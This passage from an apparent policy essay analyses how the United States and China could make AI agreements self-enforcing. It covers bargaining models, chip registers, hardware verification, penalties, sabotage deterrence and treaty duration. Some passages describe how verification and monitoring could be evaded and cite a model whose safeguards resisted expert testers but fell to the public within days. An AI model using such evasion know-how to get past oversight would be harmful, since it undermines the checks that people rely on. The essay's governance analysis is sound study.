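Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, finds a similar difficulty within states. A ruler who shares power makes the opposition stronger, and the opposition can't promise not to use that strength. The ruler may therefore refuse to share power even when this will cause a revolt.

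A leader in AI has the same worry about any concession that could help its rival catch up, including letting inspectors see how it trains its models. Fearon adds that such bargains fail only if the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in power. A complete copy of the leader's best model could cause a jump that large. Access to the model over the internet probably wouldn't, and the leader could withdraw that access.

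### When the threat of retaliation is enough

States keep many agreements that nobody enforces, because they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 unit a year to each side, and that any violation leads to permanent hostility worth only 0.4 a year. Cheating brings a one-off gain of 5 units. With the same discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9 units today. A party that cheats gets:

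5 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.6

So it keeps the agreement, though only just. Now suppose cheating also has a 10% chance of winning a permanent advantage worth 20, after which the rival can no longer retaliate. Cheating is then worth:

5 + 0.9 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.24

This is more than 9, so the agreement collapses. Even a 2.5% chance of winning the prize would have been enough to break it. When the chance is small, the agreement can survive if the parties care more about the future. But if the prize brings the same benefit every year, a party with a better than one-in-three chance of winning it is better off cheating, however much it cares about the future.

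Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings don't help them, because a dead man can't retaliate.

A more modest advantage from moving first can also leave too little to divide. Suppose two states are dividing 100 units, and fighting costs each of them 10. If both would attack at once, with even odds, each needs at least 40 units to stay at peace. If whoever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning, each needs at least 55, for a total of 110, which is more than the 100 available. Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace for some time with the same weapons. AI is less reassuring because each new generation of models could change what a surprise breakaway would achieve.

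Forethought concludes that retaliation can hold an AI agreement together if the parties can observe each other's capabilities, care enough about the future, and can't win through any single violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped meet the last condition by limiting defences against nuclear weapons, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. Each party to an AI agreement could similarly give the other a way to disable its systems. But Forethought worries that one side could secretly assemble what it needs to break away, which would make the balance too fragile to rely on.

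Staying ready to retaliate also costs money. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. An agreement that requires both sides to keep huge data centres ready for a race could likewise become unattractive, even if nobody cheats.

### Terms that move with the lead

The parties could adjust the agreement's terms whenever the leader is about to leave. Economists have worked out the best way to do this for contracts that no court enforces. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Thomas and Worrall, 1988) models a firm that doesn't mind risk and a worker who does. The market wage changes at random, and either side can leave the contract at any time to hire or work at that wage.

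For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which both the worker and the employer would stay. The best self-enforcing contract keeps the wage fixed while it is inside this range. If a market shift puts the wage outside the range, the contract changes it by the smallest amount that brings it back in. The worker gets a steadier income than the market offers, and neither side ever wants to leave.

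*Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1996), by the economist Narayana Kocherlakota, is about parties who insure each other but can't commit to future payments. They can share their risks fully if they are patient enough, but otherwise partial insurance is the best they can do.

The same rule applies to the coin flip over 10,000 units, where both sides have logarithmic utility. The table tracks an even split as the American chance of winning changes from year to year. For simplicity, each side compares keeping its current share with racing immediately.

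| Year | Chance that the US wins | US shares that both would accept | US share under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 to 9,900 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 3,981 to 9,997 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 6,310 to 9,998 | 6,310 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 100 to 9,900 | 6,310 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.6 to 3,690 | 3,690 |

In year 2, the United States is far ahead but still prefers 5,000 units to a race. In year 3, it would leave the agreement if it got less than 6,310 units, so China gives up just enough to keep it in, and the split becomes about 6,310 to 3,690. When the odds return to even in year 4, the split stays the same because China would still rather keep 3,690 units than race.

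Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The dynamics of political compromise*, found this kind of memory in a model of two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed pie. The party in power can take as much as it likes but shares because it may lose power later. Its share depends on how strong it is now and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took office. Dixit and colleagues also found that supermajority rules, a common way to restrain whoever is in power, can lead to less compromise. This is a reason to be cautious about requiring a two-thirds vote, as the draft treaty does for large training runs, although an international council is quite different from a two-party legislature.

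Flexible terms reduce an agreement's value only slightly when the lead shifts moderately. Suppose the odds start even and are equally likely to move to 95% for either side. Each country then expects to end up with either 6,310 or 3,690 units, which it values as much as a guaranteed 4,825, only slightly less than a guaranteed 5,000. If the odds move to 99% for one side, the figure drops to about 2,830. If the shift makes one side certain to win, that side will accept nothing less than everything, and the agreement is worth 100 units, the same as the original coin flip.

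Terms that adjust to the lead protect the laggard well against a bad year, but not at all against a decisive defeat, the loss it most wants to insure against. They could work as part of an agreement that also stops the lead from becoming decisive. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) similarly treats power-sharing between a ruler and an opposition as fragile, because the ruler occasionally gets a chance to grab more power.

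### Sharing technology to keep the laggard in the race

A leader has a reason to keep its promises as long as the laggard could go back to racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, proposes a bargain that preserves this threat. The leader shares some of its technology, and in return the laggard stops trying to build the most powerful systems. The paper compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

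In the model, two states add to their AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any new discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewarding the winner and harming the loser in every later period. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, they return to racing permanently.

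Paying the laggard in cash can fail where giving it technology works. A laggard that does no research falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing again while it still can. The leader expects that, so it stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so the deal never begins. This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. In other cases, cash works and technology doesn't.

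Whether the bargain holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. Stafford and Trager give an example in which each researcher has a 40% chance of a discovery per period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. The winner gains 1 unit per period from transformative AI, and the loser loses 4. With these numbers, both sides keep the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather race, because it might overtake the leader. If the lead is three or more, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win anyway.

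Lower stakes can make a deal harder to reach. If the penalty for losing is only 1 unit per period, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it never shares. A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without compensation if ordinary discoveries are worth little, but both sides race at any gap if those discoveries are worth a great deal.

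The bargain doesn't always need good monitoring. A laggard that does research in secret has to pay for it and risks an accident that would expose it, so it is sometimes better off waiting for the leader's discoveries. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. But after a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell this apart from cheating.

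The main weakness of this bargain is that the leader still gets transformative AI first. The model ends at that point. The laggard is compensated for giving up the race but has no protection against the consequences of losing it, so a state that fears domination would need a further promise about what happens afterwards. The middle range of gaps also exists only if each discovery is unlikely to be the decisive one, which suggests that the bargain would weaken as transformative AI approached. An American leader may also have less to offer than the model assumes, because Chinese developers already learn a lot by copying American AI systems.

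The gap is measured in discoveries, so nobody can tell whether a lead of seven months is too small, too large or about right.

### Restraint without a treaty

A leader could also try to reassure its rivals on its own. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could make a preventive attack less likely by promising not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

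The first difficulty is that the leader could gain a great deal by breaking the agreement. In Forethought's coin-flip example, each country starts with 10 units. If the United States promised China half of the future and then gained the power to take all of it, it would gain 5,000 units by breaking the promise. To deter it, a penalty would have to be at least that large, which is 500 times what the United States owned when it made the promise.

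Ordinary ways of showing good faith fall far short of this. The president could make a public promise, but American voters might not punish him for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would spend the money too, since it has more to gain than a sincere government from avoiding an early war.

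The government's intentions could also change. Patell and Guest show that, even if a rival trusts the present government completely, it will hold back from a preventive war only if:

(chance that the government turns aggressive) ≤ (cost of a preventive war) / (cost of being dominated)

If being dominated would be five times as bad as a war, the rival would accept at most a 20% chance of domination to avoid war. A new president could take office before the United States gained its advantage, and power might change the current president's intentions.

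Some modest measures could still help, especially in combination. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave. Congress could demand to be consulted before any first strike and tighten the rules for reporting covert action. The wording would need care. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

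More ambitiously, the United States could try to make domination impossible by building AI systems that can't or won't help with it. Developers don't yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. Rivals would also want proof that the United States had no secret model without the same limits. An AI that refused to design weapons could still do general research that led to weapons, or help to build a successor that didn't refuse. Preventing it from building such a successor would mean locking in the AI's behaviour across generations, which could make mistakes much harder to correct.

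Patell and Guest also suggest keeping many of America's AI chips in a country it has little control over. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Because the host would never have to return the chips, the United States couldn't wait to get them back before breaking its promise. It might be powerful enough to take them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

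Weapons could also have built-in limits. A missile might disable itself when it enters a particular country's airspace, which requires it only to track its location. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to detect whether one has happened, and both its owner and its enemies would have reasons to fool it. Either kind of limit would reassure a rival only if it covered enough of the American arsenal. Another proposal is to cut power to important military data centres automatically after an American first strike, but the United States could build replacements without the automatic cutoff.

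Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up this much sovereignty today. But a rival unsure about the threat would need less reassurance, and a temporary guarantee might also be enough. For example, another country could hold US assets until several years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

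## How could violations be detected and punished?

The United States and China would each want to know how easily the other could violate an agreement without being caught or punished. In the insurance model, a party offered 5,000 units would sign only if the agreement was unlikely to fail and leave it with 1 unit. The further ahead the party was, the less risk it would accept. The table shows how reliable enforcement would need to be to stay within those limits, and the yearly risk they would allow for an agreement meant to last ten years.

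| Chance of winning the race | Reliability needed | Highest acceptable risk of failure over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54 | 6% a year |
| 80% | 0.87 | 1.4% a year |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.3% a year |

Nobody could show in advance that an untried system had only a 0.3% chance of failing each year.

Enforcement can be less reliable if the rival may never try to cheat. If a leader with a 90% chance of winning thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will ever try to break away, enforcement has to stop about 91% of attempts. For a leader with an 80% chance of winning, stopping 55% would be enough. Penalties also lower this requirement, because a rival that expects to be punished for cheating is less likely to try.

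### What monitors could see

Some agreements are much easier to verify than others. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could already verify a deal to pool AI resources for a common goal, but would need several years of work before they could verify rules on what data centres compute. Even then, they would have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons. So a joint lab, which would require the leader to give up the most, is also the easiest arrangement to verify. A deal that covered only data centres would leave weapons, one possible route to a decisive advantage, poorly monitored.

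Monitoring could begin with chips, since a government can count them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require a declared facility for any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days. According to the draft, intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, but it is unclear whether they could locate one of 1,000, and they would have real difficulty below 100.

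A register of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Human inspectors could start checking that sooner than most other forms of monitoring could, but they may remember secrets unrelated to the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, supplements its inspectors with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but no comparable network exists for AI.

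Special hardware could do some of the inspectors' work. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that engineers might need only several months of focused effort to build devices that sit outside the AI chips, for example in network equipment. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years to spread. Each side would also have to trust the other's chips, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

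Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected the code, then ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks such methods are probably good enough for commercial models, but warns against relying on them to withstand the United States or China.

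Harack proposes a neutral data centre, guarded by both sides, for checks that involve state secrets. As a country's AI system runs, hardware produces short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The country later brings the data to the neutral centre, where the codes prove that nobody has swapped the data. The other side's tests then run on it, and only the verdict leaves the building. The tests stay secret too, so the country can't prepare its system to pass them.

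Engineers have so far tested parts of a verification system on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, which records network traffic and reruns computations to check whether they match what the operator declared. Amodo builds this kind of equipment, so it has an interest in being optimistic about it. A government-funded team tries to break a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing and publishes its results, including failures.

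*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) found that most verification mechanisms were immature, but that a government that made them a priority could have minimal versions in months and robust ones in a few years. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, still described the mechanisms as varying in maturity and called for more research and testing. Political work on verification has started more slowly than technical work. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September include no verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

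### What people could reveal

Better algorithms would gradually undermine any limit on chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what once took more than 400. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and verify the ban by watching people.

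By one estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside selected organisations. Anthropic already gives METR somewhat similar access to its staff and internal data. But a few people working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

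Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 such people has a 99% chance of exposure within the year, while one with 20 has an 18% chance. The draft would offer informants asylum and secure ways to report. It leaves out cash rewards, which might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Even with these protections, a researcher who reported a secret military programme would be taking an enormous risk, so 1% could be far too high.

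Intelligence agencies can check declarations against satellite images, power use and reports from their own informants. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, this should reveal the broad shape of a rival's activities but would not reliably reveal the details of its computations. These methods can be used in combination, so none has to be sufficient by itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 mechanisms and shows how to assemble them into six layers, each of which covers every part of the verification task.

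### Would detection come in time?

Catching a violator helps only if the other side can still respond:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to pull ahead

According to the draft's calculations, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A quarterly register could miss the start of such a run, but there would be some time to find it by other methods.

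A party that violated the agreement openly could move faster than one that hid its violation. With 100,000 chips in declared facilities, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Everyone would know almost at once, so the danger would be that the other parties decide too slowly or respond too weakly. The draft acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones.

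One training run probably wouldn't produce a decisive advantage. METR estimated in 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which gives a rough sense of how far ahead a violator could get before its rival responded. If the violator progressed at that pace while its rival stood still, its models could handle tasks about one and a half times as long as its rival's after two months, and ten times as long after a year. The agreement could probably survive a two-month lead, but perhaps not a one-year lead. If AI automates AI research, even two months could be too long.

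Under the draft, a party has five days to answer a complaint, and a suspected site must open within 24 hours of a call for inspection. But that call must come from an executive council that acts only by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would also cause delay.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

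In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a second processor that could produce verifiable claims about what each chip has done and will do. They distinguish agreements based on verification from agreements based on shared rules, which the hardware would follow. They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, both sides could have good reason to keep such agreements.

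The first party to defect gains less if the chips block forbidden work than if they only report it. Suppose the other side takes two months to respond and progress is proportional to available computing power. If the chips only report violations, the defector gets two months of progress at full speed. If they block forbidden work and the defector has only a tenth of its computing power outside the system, it gets the equivalent of about six days of full-speed progress.

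However, the victim's chips would be blocked too. If the victim needed six months to get them working again, the defector would gain about 18 days' worth of progress. That is still less than under the reporting design. But the rules should release everyone else as soon as one party breaks them, so that the most law-abiding party isn't the slowest to recover.

Each side would also have to trust the second processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They estimate that this might raise the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the total. Alternatively, each bloc could build the protective enclosures for the other's chips. Inspectors could examine one chip in a thousand to catch tampering during manufacture. At that stage, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch with 1,000 compromised chips and a 95% chance of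 detecting one with 3,000. Sampling protects much less against the theft of a single model, which might require only one compromised chip.

### Which penalties would deter a violator?

Suppose a party with 5,000 units considers a secret attempt to take all 10,000. It succeeds unless the other side catches it in time, in which case it suffers a penalty. Success would raise its utility by only 0.30, from 3.70 to 4. So with logarithmic utility, it will keep the agreement if:

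chance of timely detection > 0.30 / (4 − utility after the penalty)

| Penalty | What the violator is left with | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions that cost a tenth of its share | 4,500 units | 87% |
| Sanctions that cost half its share | 2,500 units | 50% |
| A new race it has a 90% chance of winning | worth 3,981 units | 75% |
| A new race it has an 80% chance of winning | worth 1,585 units | 38% |
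| A new race it has a 50% chance of winning | worth 100 units | 15% |
| Loss of everything | 1 unit | 8% |

Even poor monitoring can deter a risk-averse party if the penalty is harsh enough. A risk-neutral party would be much harder to deter, because it would cheat unless cheating carried at least a 50% chance of losing everything.

Mild sanctions do little in this model, and the historical record isn't encouraging either. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons under UN sanctions. Sanctions on Iran achieved more, since it accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for the lifting of most of them. But the United States and China have much larger economies, and sanctions against either would also hurt the countries that imposed them.

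The threat to resume racing, which supports cooperation in repeated games, deters evenly matched rivals but does little to deter a clear leader, because a leader with a 90% chance of winning loses little if the agreement collapses. The leader insists on the most reliable enforcement, but the laggard has a greater need for a penalty that doesn't depend on who would win a race.

Shared control of computing could provide such a penalty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft mentions switches with which either side could permanently shut down the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences. This penalty would come close to the bottom row of the table, since a party without chips can't race. It would also hurt the United States most, because American labs have far more computing power to lose. It would therefore address the laggard's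 problem well, but an American president would find it very hard to agree to. China could, for example, threaten to use the switch in a dispute over Taiwan. The draft leaves these devices out and relies on milder deterrents.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate its rivals through AI would have to expect them to sabotage the project. This threat does not depend on a treaty, but like the danger of a preventive attack, it could make a leader more willing to sign one.

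The draft agreement would write a similar threat into law. If a party had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or, as a last resort, carry out military strikes. It would have to explain its targets publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

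The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and either might retaliate after a strike on a data centre near a city, even if it had promised not to. A rival that doubted the other side would dare to attack might go ahead with a violation anyway. A state that feared sabotage would also have reason to hide and protect its data centres, which would make compliance harder to verify.

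### Giving the job to an AI

Human leaders may hesitate to carry out a punishment that also hurts their own country. Forethought suggests that each side could authorize AI systems to retaliate. It compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation, except that the AI could answer a small violation with a small penalty. The two countries could also jointly build an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to their agreement.

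An enforcer strong enough to discipline a great power would be worth capturing, and Forethought thinks this has made a world police force unworkable in the past. Forethought suggests that the parties could design an AI enforcer together, so that in principle its motives were easy to verify and impossible to tamper with. Nobody can do this yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in its draft that present training methods don't produce AI that people can trust with such power, which is its main reason for wanting a halt. If an agreement is meant to give people time to solve that problem, its enforcement can't depend on the solution.

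### Espionage and false alarms

Inspections may reveal much more than whether a party is cheating. In the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

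Daley expects AI to make this trade-off worse. Better analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but also help them infer secrets from the same data. Limiting what inspectors could see would leave doubts, which opponents at home could use to demand more intrusive checks. Daley also thinks a leader that expected a lasting and decisive advantage would have no incentive to accept monitoring. The insurance argument applies only to a leader less certain of such an advantage.

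Harack's answer to the espionage problem is that a program, unlike a human inspector, can delete everything it collects except the verdict. If the neutral data centre worked as planned, it would remove much of the conflict between protecting secrets and verifying compliance. Until someone builds one, governments can at least keep AI chips away from weapons laboratories and other sensitive sites. The draft would also allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities, though it acknowledges that other parties might find this unfair.

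False alarms could be as dangerous as missed violations, particularly if the penalty were a military strike. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a party is cheating in a given year, and that monitoring catches 90% of cheaters but also wrongly accuses 5% of honest parties. An alarm would then be false slightly more than half the time. If two independent systems with the same error rates both raised an alarm, the accusation would be right about 95% of the time. But waiting for both would reduce the share of cheaters caught from 90% to 81%. One alarm could reasonably trigger an inspection, and two could trigger a penalty.

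Somebody still has to decide that a violation has occurred. If the United States and China must both agree, as in the draft, neither can use the council against the other, but a violator can veto its own punishment. Chip licences that lapse unless both sides renew them would solve that problem, since a violator can't veto a refusal to renew. They would also let either side shut down the other's chips without proving a violation.

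## How long should an agreement last, and how should it end?

If both sides had to keep renewing chip licences, either one could in effect end the agreement whenever it liked. An easy exit makes an agreement less frightening to sign, but it also makes the agreement less useful as insurance, because one side could leave just when the other needed its protection.

Suppose the United States and China have even odds today and agree to split the 10,000 units evenly, but only for five years. They then negotiate again, and each gets its minimum plus half the surplus. The table shows what this agreement would be worth to each country today, assuming that utility is logarithmic and that the odds are equally likely to move in favour of either country.

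| Leader's chance of winning after five years | Leader's new share | Laggard's new share | Value of the agreement today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 95% | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |

A permanent even split would be worth 5,000 units in every row. Most of that value remains after a moderate shift, but more than half is lost if one side becomes almost certain to win. If the new talks failed, both countries would return to the original coin flip, worth 100 units.

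A country that is ahead has reason to want a short agreement. In the insurance model, a leader with a 90% chance of winning preferred to wait a year before making a permanent deal. A one-year deal followed by new talks would still let it negotiate a permanent deal a year later, and would protect it in the meantime. The laggard, which wanted a permanent deal at once, would be worse off under this arrangement.

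*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts an agreement that is hard to leave. Such a state will often demand a bigger share or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or an expiry date. Both AI powers could expect to grow stronger. Washington might expect automated research to widen its lead, and Beijing might expect better chips to close the gap.

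### Why so many agreements expire

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports from a random sample of 234 that most international agreements have an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, a chapter on the same research, puts the share at over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

An end date can insure a state against an agreement that turns out badly. A state that can't predict how an agreement will turn out may reject a permanent one but accept one that lasts a few years. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) found that states use end dates more when they face more uncertainty and are more risk-averse, and less when this flexibility has greater drawbacks. So risk aversion could make a leader in AI want an agreement, but also want a way out of a bad one.

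The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas, which also determined each exporter's voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted quotas that could change. According to Koremenos, a limited term settled the dispute because every member could accept the quotas for that long. The members cooperated for decades through a series of agreements, changing the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the last. This precedent may not carry over to AI, because coffee exporters had years to adjust and none could use one good harvest to take over the market permanently.

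A long term can also make the first negotiation harder. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, summarises Fearon's argument that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time are more willing to keep an agreement, but have more reason to fight over its terms.

Many agreements also let a party leave early. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites a sample of 142 treaties, 60% of which had an exit clause, usually with six or twelve months' notice. More than half of the security treaties had no exit clause. States seldom use these clauses. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, only 191 had ever lost a member this way.

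Powerful states can still get better terms by leaving an agreement. In the mid-1990s, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the existing world trade agreement, which had special provisions for developing countries, and joined a new one. Developing countries then had to accept a broad package that favoured American and European interests. A leader in AI could similarly threaten to leave an oversight agreement unless it got more votes or a higher limit on its own training runs.

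A milder option is an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its obligations temporarily. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2003) finds that such clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and more durable if using them carries a penalty agreed in advance. Countries used the main escape clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but Helfer notes that compensation and retaliation came to play only a trivial role. A temporary tariff does limited damage, but a few months without limits on AI training could let a leader get too far ahead for the others to catch up, so an escape clause would probably have to exclude frontier training.

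### What happens if nobody acts

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 missiles and bombers each, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). It had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia halted inspections and data exchanges in 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), although both sides said they still observed the limits.

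In September 2025, President Putin offered to extend the treaty for a year. Trump called this a "good idea", but a Putin aide said the United States never formally replied, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. By January, Trump was saying "If it expires, it expires", Salon's *We’re at risk of an arms race* (2026) reported. He wanted a better agreement that included China, which refused to join because its arsenal was much smaller. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

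*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no dialogue between them. On 20 November, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov still saw no basis for new talks, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

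New START's expiry date gave the United States a chance to hold out for a wider agreement, but ten months later it still didn't have one. A treaty without an end date might have failed too. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. But withdrawing took a deliberate decision, which the president had to explain in public, whereas New START ended because nobody replaced it.

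*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which both superpowers signed, came into force in 1961 and has no expiry date, so it continues unless somebody acts. After 30 years, any of the main parties could call a review conference, according to the text printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1975). Forethought suggests that this provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. An AI agreement would need its first review much sooner, but it could also continue by default.

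### When should the limits loosen?

The parties to an AI agreement would probably want to relax its limits once they knew how to build more powerful systems safely. Earlier treaties offer little help in writing such a condition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight cases:

- the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successors
- the Washington Naval Treaty
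- the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons
- the Paris Agreement on climate change
- the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

None has specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. They mainly set out how a single state can leave.

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used to train an AI system and would raise the cap in steps. Finke judges the possible conditions for raising it by four criteria, listed here from most to least weight. A condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real danger even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper. It should leave states enough sovereignty that they aren't tempted to cheat. The parties should be able to verify that it has been met. Finally, it helps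 if there is a precedent, meaning that something similar has worked before. Finke rates the options as follows.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
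| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

An agreement could end on a fixed date, which is easy to check but arrives whether or not AI has become safer. It could instead end after a period without incidents, but that record might be little evidence about more powerful systems than the agreement's limits allow, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. If the agreement ended only when a global project included a particular state, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

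Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, scores highest on accuracy but is hard to define. One possible condition is that expert testers fail to make a model produce harmful answers. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours but never got harmful answers from in all ten test cases. When the developers let the public try, several people succeeded within five days.

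Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions for raising the cap until later. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer and agreed binding limits two years later. Because AI moves faster, Finke would start with the limits.

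The agreement is most vulnerable in its fifth year, because a leader that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that the agreement might move to the next phase if only some of the parties approve, but that wouldn't make a reluctant leader stay. The cap would also weaken on its own. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after five years a run at the cap would achieve what once took 243 times as much computation.

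### Four months' notice

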